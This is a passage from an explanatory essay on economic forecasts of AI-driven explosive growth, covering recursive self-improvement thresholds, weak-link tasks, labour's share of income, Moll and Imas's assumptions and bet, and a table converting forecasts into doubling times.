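Research in the economy as a whole falls far short of this condition. MacAskill and Moorhouse use estimates by Bloom and colleagues in which λ is 0.75 and φ is −1.4, so the sum is −0.65. Research on AI itself may be easier to speed up. In *The Economics of Recursive Self-Improvement*, Cunningham, Althoff and colleagues (2026) calculate that AI progress would sustain its own acceleration if each extra point on the Epoch Capabilities Index made AI research at least 15% more productive. The index combines many AI benchmarks into one score.

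Cunningham and colleagues estimate the actual gain since coding agents appeared at roughly 9%, based on reports of how much AI speeds up engineers' work. The gain has been rising, so AI research could reach the threshold soon. But that might have little effect on the rest of the economy, because AI could get much better at improving its own code without getting much better at running a hospital.

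Ord adds that each round of improvement takes time. Suppose AI first doubles its own speed in two years. The faster AI makes the next doubling in one year, then in six months, and so on, so its speed would reach infinity after four years. But if no round can take less than three months, AI will be only 32 times as fast after four years, and its speed will then double every three months. With a minimum time per round, growth can accelerate enormously, but it can't reach infinity. It might settle at a new, much faster exponential rate, like one of Hanson's growth modes.

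The feedback is stronger if machines also do all the work in production, because higher output then pays for more computers and laboratories. Let A stand for technology in general again, and suppose output is A·K. Ignoring wear, capital grows at the rate s·A. If a fixed share of output goes to research, technology eventually grows at some fraction m of capital's growth rate:

growth of A = m·s·A

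Technology's growth rate is now proportional to its level, as in the hyperbolic equation with a scale effect of 1. If research gets harder, m is lower, but growth still accelerates. With λ at 0.75 and φ at −1.4, m is about 0.28. If s·A starts at 0.08, as in the 3% example, the curve reaches infinity after 1/(0.28 × 0.08) years, or about 45. So even an economy that meets the condition for hyperbolic growth can take decades to speed up much.

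A simulation by Davidson, Halperin and colleagues (2026), in *When Does Automating AI Research Produce Explosive Growth?*, gives a much earlier date. AI takes over all software research but only 5% of the work in other sectors, and growth reaches a singularity within six years. They based the simulation on recent trends in AI, which has improved far faster than technology in general. Trammell and Korinek, reviewing the wider literature, conclude that machines able to do all the work in production would raise growth dramatically, even without automated research. Automating research would speed this up but might not be enough by itself.

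### Is labour now what land once was?

*Explosive growth from substitution* compares labour today to land in Britain before coal and steam made land less important. The software industry grew from 1970 to 2022 while still depending on people, much as towns and early industry grew while still depending on land. AI might make people less important to production.

If so, labour's share of income should fall. Aghion, Jones and Jones's *Artificial Intelligence and Economic Growth* starts from a simple model in which machines take over a growing share of tasks. When technology improves, people invest part of the extra output in more machines, which produce still more output. As in Hansen and Prescott's model, output per person eventually grows at the rate of productivity growth divided by labour's share of income. If productivity grows by 1.2% a year, output per person eventually grows by 2% a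 year when labour's share is 60%, 4% when it is 30%, and 12% when it is 10%. For growth of 30%, labour's share would have to fall to 4%.

*Explosive growth from substitution* acknowledges that labour's share has barely fallen in the 2020s. Labour also has many more uses than farmland had, so it may be harder to replace. Even in Britain, land's weight in production fell by only 25 percentage points in the century after 1760. In the most extreme of Anthropic's published scenarios, labour's share of US income falls by 15 points before 2030, more than fifteen times as fast.

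But labour's share of income is a poor early warning. Jones and Tonetti estimate that US machines did 33% of tasks in 1950 and 81% in 2023, while capital's share of income rose only from 35% to 42%. The task figures are rough, because they come from asking ChatGPT which tasks machines had taken over. The pattern still makes sense, because when machines take over a task, its price falls, and a larger share of spending goes to work that still needs people.

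In one of Jones and Tonetti's projections, machines eventually take over almost everything, but capital's share settles at about 37% and growth still accelerates. A stable labour share is therefore good evidence that AI hasn't replaced labour yet, but weak evidence that growth won't speed up.

### The jobs machines can't do

Suppose treating a patient takes staff 20 minutes of paperwork and 40 minutes of care. If AI does the paperwork instantly, staff can treat 50% more patients. A better AI won't increase that further, because each patient still needs 40 minutes of care from staff.

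| Minutes that still need staff | Patients treated per hour of staff time |
|---|---|
| 60 | 1 |
| 40 | 1.5 |
| 20 | 3 |
| 6 | 10 |
| 1 | 60 |
| 0 | no limit |

Most of the gain comes at the end. If machines took over one more minute of work each year, the number of patients would grow by 1.7% in the first year, by 10% when the remaining time fell from 11 minutes to 10, and by 100% when it fell from two minutes to one.

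Economists use the term "weak links" for tasks that hold everything else back. In *AI and Our Economic Future* (2026), Jones uses weak links to explain why people are not 100 million times as productive as they were in the 1970s, even though they have 100 million times as many transistors on their desks. He thinks it quite possible that AI will make growth accelerate, but only after machines have taken over the vast majority of the weak links.

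Jones and Tonetti calculate how much output would rise if machines became infinitely good at tasks that account for a share x of the economy:

output multiplies by (1 / (1 − x))^(σ/(1−σ))

The elasticity σ measures how easily more of one task makes up for less of another. Software is about 2% of US output, so with σ at 0.5, unlimited free software would raise output by only about 2%. Work that people can do remotely on a computer is perhaps a third of output. With σ at 0.3, the value Jones and Tonetti use, infinite productivity in that third would raise output by just under a fifth.

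This result depends heavily on σ. Output rises by 50% if σ is 0.5, more than triples if σ is 0.75, and has no limit if σ is 1. Published estimates of σ range from below 1 to above it.

The formula also leaves the replaced workers idle. If they all moved to the remaining jobs and did them equally well, then with σ still at 0.3 output would rise by about 48% instead of 19%. Spread over 15 years, that would add 2.6 percentage points to annual growth instead of 1.2.

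Jones and Tonetti also simulate future US growth. If automation continues at its historical pace, growth reaches only 2.5% a year by 2075. If machines everywhere improve as fast as they have in the computer industry, growth approaches 10% by 2040, and income becomes infinite before 2060 unless some tasks always need people. This faster scenario starts with growth of 4.2%, about twice the actual rate. If 3% of tasks always need people, growth in either scenario eventually slows to 0.5% a year, the assumed rate at which people get better at those tasks.

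*Weak Links and Limits to Economic Growth* (Bayesian Investor, 2026) predicts that automation will come sooner than Jones allows and that growth will reach at least 30% by 2040, compared with 13% in the fastest scenario in the version of Jones's work it discusses. *Why Economists and AI optimists talk past each other* (Coey, 2026) likewise attributes most of the disagreement between economists and AI developers to how seriously each group takes weak links.

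A limited gain in output can still produce very fast growth for a while if automation happens quickly. A 48% rise in output adds 2.6 points a year over 15 years but 20 points a year over two. This may be partly why Epoch AI's *AI and Explosive Growth Redux* gets such different results even though its model also includes weak links. In its simulations, growth can exceed 20% a year with only 30% of tasks automated, and passes 30% a year when between 50% and 70% are automated. Growth from a rapid changeover ends when the changeover does, unless machines keep taking over new tasks.

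### Five assumptions and a bet

Moll and Imas accept that standard growth theory allows double-digit growth, but they think it would happen within 10 to 15 years only if five assumptions all held. AI would have to automate work quickly across the whole economy. People would have to keep spending heavily on the goods and services it automated, rather than shift their money to things that still needed people or scarce materials. There would have to be buyers for the extra output and firms willing to invest in producing it. AI-driven cyberattacks would have to not destroy much of what the economy produces. Finally, AI would have to make technology improve explosively by automating research.

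The five assumptions aren't independent. For example, fast automation would give firms a strong reason to invest. If each assumption had an 80% chance of holding, the chance of all five holding would therefore be higher than the roughly one-third we'd get by treating them as independent.

The assumption about research also looks unnecessary. *Economic Scenarios for Transformative AI* (Korinek, Jones and colleagues, 2026), published by the Anthropic Institute, describes an extreme scenario in which US growth reaches 15.4% a year by 2030. Almost none of that growth comes from faster research, which makes the stock of ideas 0.6% larger than it would have been without AI. It comes from AI doing work that people do now, and from a 56% larger capital stock. The scenario therefore depends mainly on the assumptions about fast automation, spending and investment.

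Moll and Imas suggest that forecasters start with how rich they expect people to be in 15 years, then work out the growth rate. Becoming twice as rich in that time takes growth of 4.7% a year, close to the 4 to 5% they consider a reasonable baseline. Growth of 16.6% a year would make people ten times as rich in 15 years and a hundred times as rich in 30. This is a useful check against choosing a growth rate carelessly, but it doesn't show that a tenfold rise is impossible.

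Marginal Revolution's *A Big Bet on Explosive AI-Driven Growth* (2026) describes a bet Moll made on this question in August 2026. MacAskill and two others staked $60,000 that US output per person would grow by at least 15% in a single year by the end of 2033, and Moll and one other person staked $240,000 that it wouldn't. The fast-growth side breaks even on average if its chance of winning is 20%. Growth is measured from the previous peak, so a rebound from a deep recession wouldn't count. Moll would win even if growth peaked at 14%, so the bet tests the claim about explosive growth, not his baseline.

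### Fast factories in a slower economy

MacAskill and Moorhouse have a good answer to the problem of weak links, the tasks that hold the economy back. Machines that can do both physical and office work could take over these tasks, and the last ones left would be the most profitable to automate. In their account, weak links delay very fast growth but prevent it only if some important tasks always need people.

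Others reply that people decide what output is worth, and they may want a human nurse, teacher or athlete even when a machine could do the job. Coyle expects that as AI's products become cheap, spending will shift towards human relationships and handmade things, and AI will make up a small share of the economy, as electricity does today.

Both sides can be right, because MacAskill and Moorhouse are talking about physical production and not GDP, as they say in a footnote. Suppose automated factories expand by 28% a year, so that they double every 2.5 years, while the rest of the economy grows by 2%. If people spend 20% of their money on what the factories make, total output grows by

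0.20 × 28 + 0.80 × 2 = 7.2% a year

and doubles in about 10 years. If the goods get so cheap that they take only 5% of spending, total growth falls to 3.3% and the doubling time rises to 21 years, even though the factories are expanding as fast as before.

Measured growth of 24% a year would therefore require machines to produce most of what people want to buy, including most services. But a thousandfold expansion of industry would transform the world even if GDP took much longer to double.

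### Current forecasts as doubling times

The next table converts recent forecasts for the United States or for rich countries generally into doubling times. A few of the forecasts are for output per person.

| Forecast or scenario | Growth per year | Doubling time |
|---|---|---|
| Korinek and colleagues, without AI | 2.0% | 35 years |
| Korinek and colleagues, modest change (2030) | 2.4% | 29 |
| Jones and Tonetti, automation at its past pace (2075) | 2.5% | 28 |
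| Moll and Imas, baseline for the next 10 to 15 years | 4 to 5% | 14 to 17 |
| Korinek and colleagues, substantial change (2030) | 5.4% | 13 |
| Jones and Tonetti, all machines improving like computers (2040) | 9.6% | 7 |
| Dario Amodei | 10 to 15% | 5 to 7 |
| Korinek and colleagues, extreme change (2030) | 15.4% | 4.5 |
| Leopold Aschenbrenner | 30% or more | 2.3 or less |
| Sholto Douglas | 100% | 1 |

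Moll and Imas collected the forecasts by Amodei, Aschenbrenner and Douglas. Amodei runs Anthropic, Douglas does research there, and Aschenbrenner used to work at OpenAI. Moll and Imas suspect that people in the industry see rapid change around them and assume that the rest of the economy will follow. AI companies also benefit when investors expect very fast growth. For both reasons, the arguments behind the forecasts deserve more weight than the number of insiders who agree, though the forecasts may still be right.

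Anthropic also published the three scenarios by Korinek and colleagues, who attach no probabilities to them. Amodei, the company's chief executive, thus expects roughly what its economists call extreme. One of those economists, Charles Jones, also developed the weak-link argument with Tonetti. The paper's outside reviewers included Moll and Daron Acemoglu, who both expect much slower growth than Amodei does. According to Anthropic's *What will our economic future look like?*, some reviewers thought the extreme scenario was more a thought experiment, while others thought the modest one understated what the data already showed. More than one said the model might underestimate how much AI could speed up technological progress.

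Korinek and colleagues also surveyed 10,980 US adults about what AI will be able to do and how widely people will use it. With the typical answers as inputs, the model projects growth of 5.3% in 2030, close to the substantial scenario. Answers from the middle half of respondents imply growth of between 3% and 10%.

The 15.4% in the extreme scenario is growth in a single year, during a rapid changeover. By 2030, AI has affected about half of the work office workers and professionals did in 2025 and more than doubled productivity on those tasks. At the same pace, it would take over the rest within a few years. For output to keep doubling every 4.5 years, machines would then have to take over physical work, but the model doesn't include advances in robotics.

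RAND's *Quantifying AI's Economic Potential* compares AI that acts on its own with AI that people use as a tool. In its simulations, AI that acts on its own adds an average of 3.8 percentage points a year to growth, but the median is 2.6, because a minority of runs with very fast growth raise the average. RAND assumes that developers will have worked out how to keep such systems safe, which is far from certain.

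Fast growth in one country would not shorten the world's doubling time nearly as much. The United States produces about 15% of world output at purchasing power parity. If it grew by 15.4% a year and the rest of the world by 3.5%, world output would grow by 5.3% and double every 13 years. For the same reason, Britain's early industrial growth hardly affected the world figures. The world's doubling time would fall to three years only if China, India and most other large economies automated as well.

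### What the data show so far

World output has not sped up, and researchers have not firmly linked the faster growth in US output per hour since 2017 to AI.

AI's effects on the labour market were also relatively muted as of September 2026, according to Korinek and colleagues, even though people were using AI much more. The evidence on starting wages in the occupations most exposed to AI was mixed.

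Building data centres adds to GDP before the AI inside them makes anyone more productive, so rising output during the building boom would be weak evidence that AI had begun to replace labour. Rising output per hour in the industries that use AI would be better evidence.

Slow growth up to 2026 is weak evidence against a later acceleration, because nearly all the difference between Korinek and colleagues' scenarios appears after 2027. Even in 2030, the modest scenario would be hard to detect, because output would be only 1.6% higher than without AI. That is about ten months of normal growth, and an ordinary recession could easily hide it. The extreme scenario would be obvious by then, with output about 40% higher than in mid-2026 and 12% of workers unemployed.
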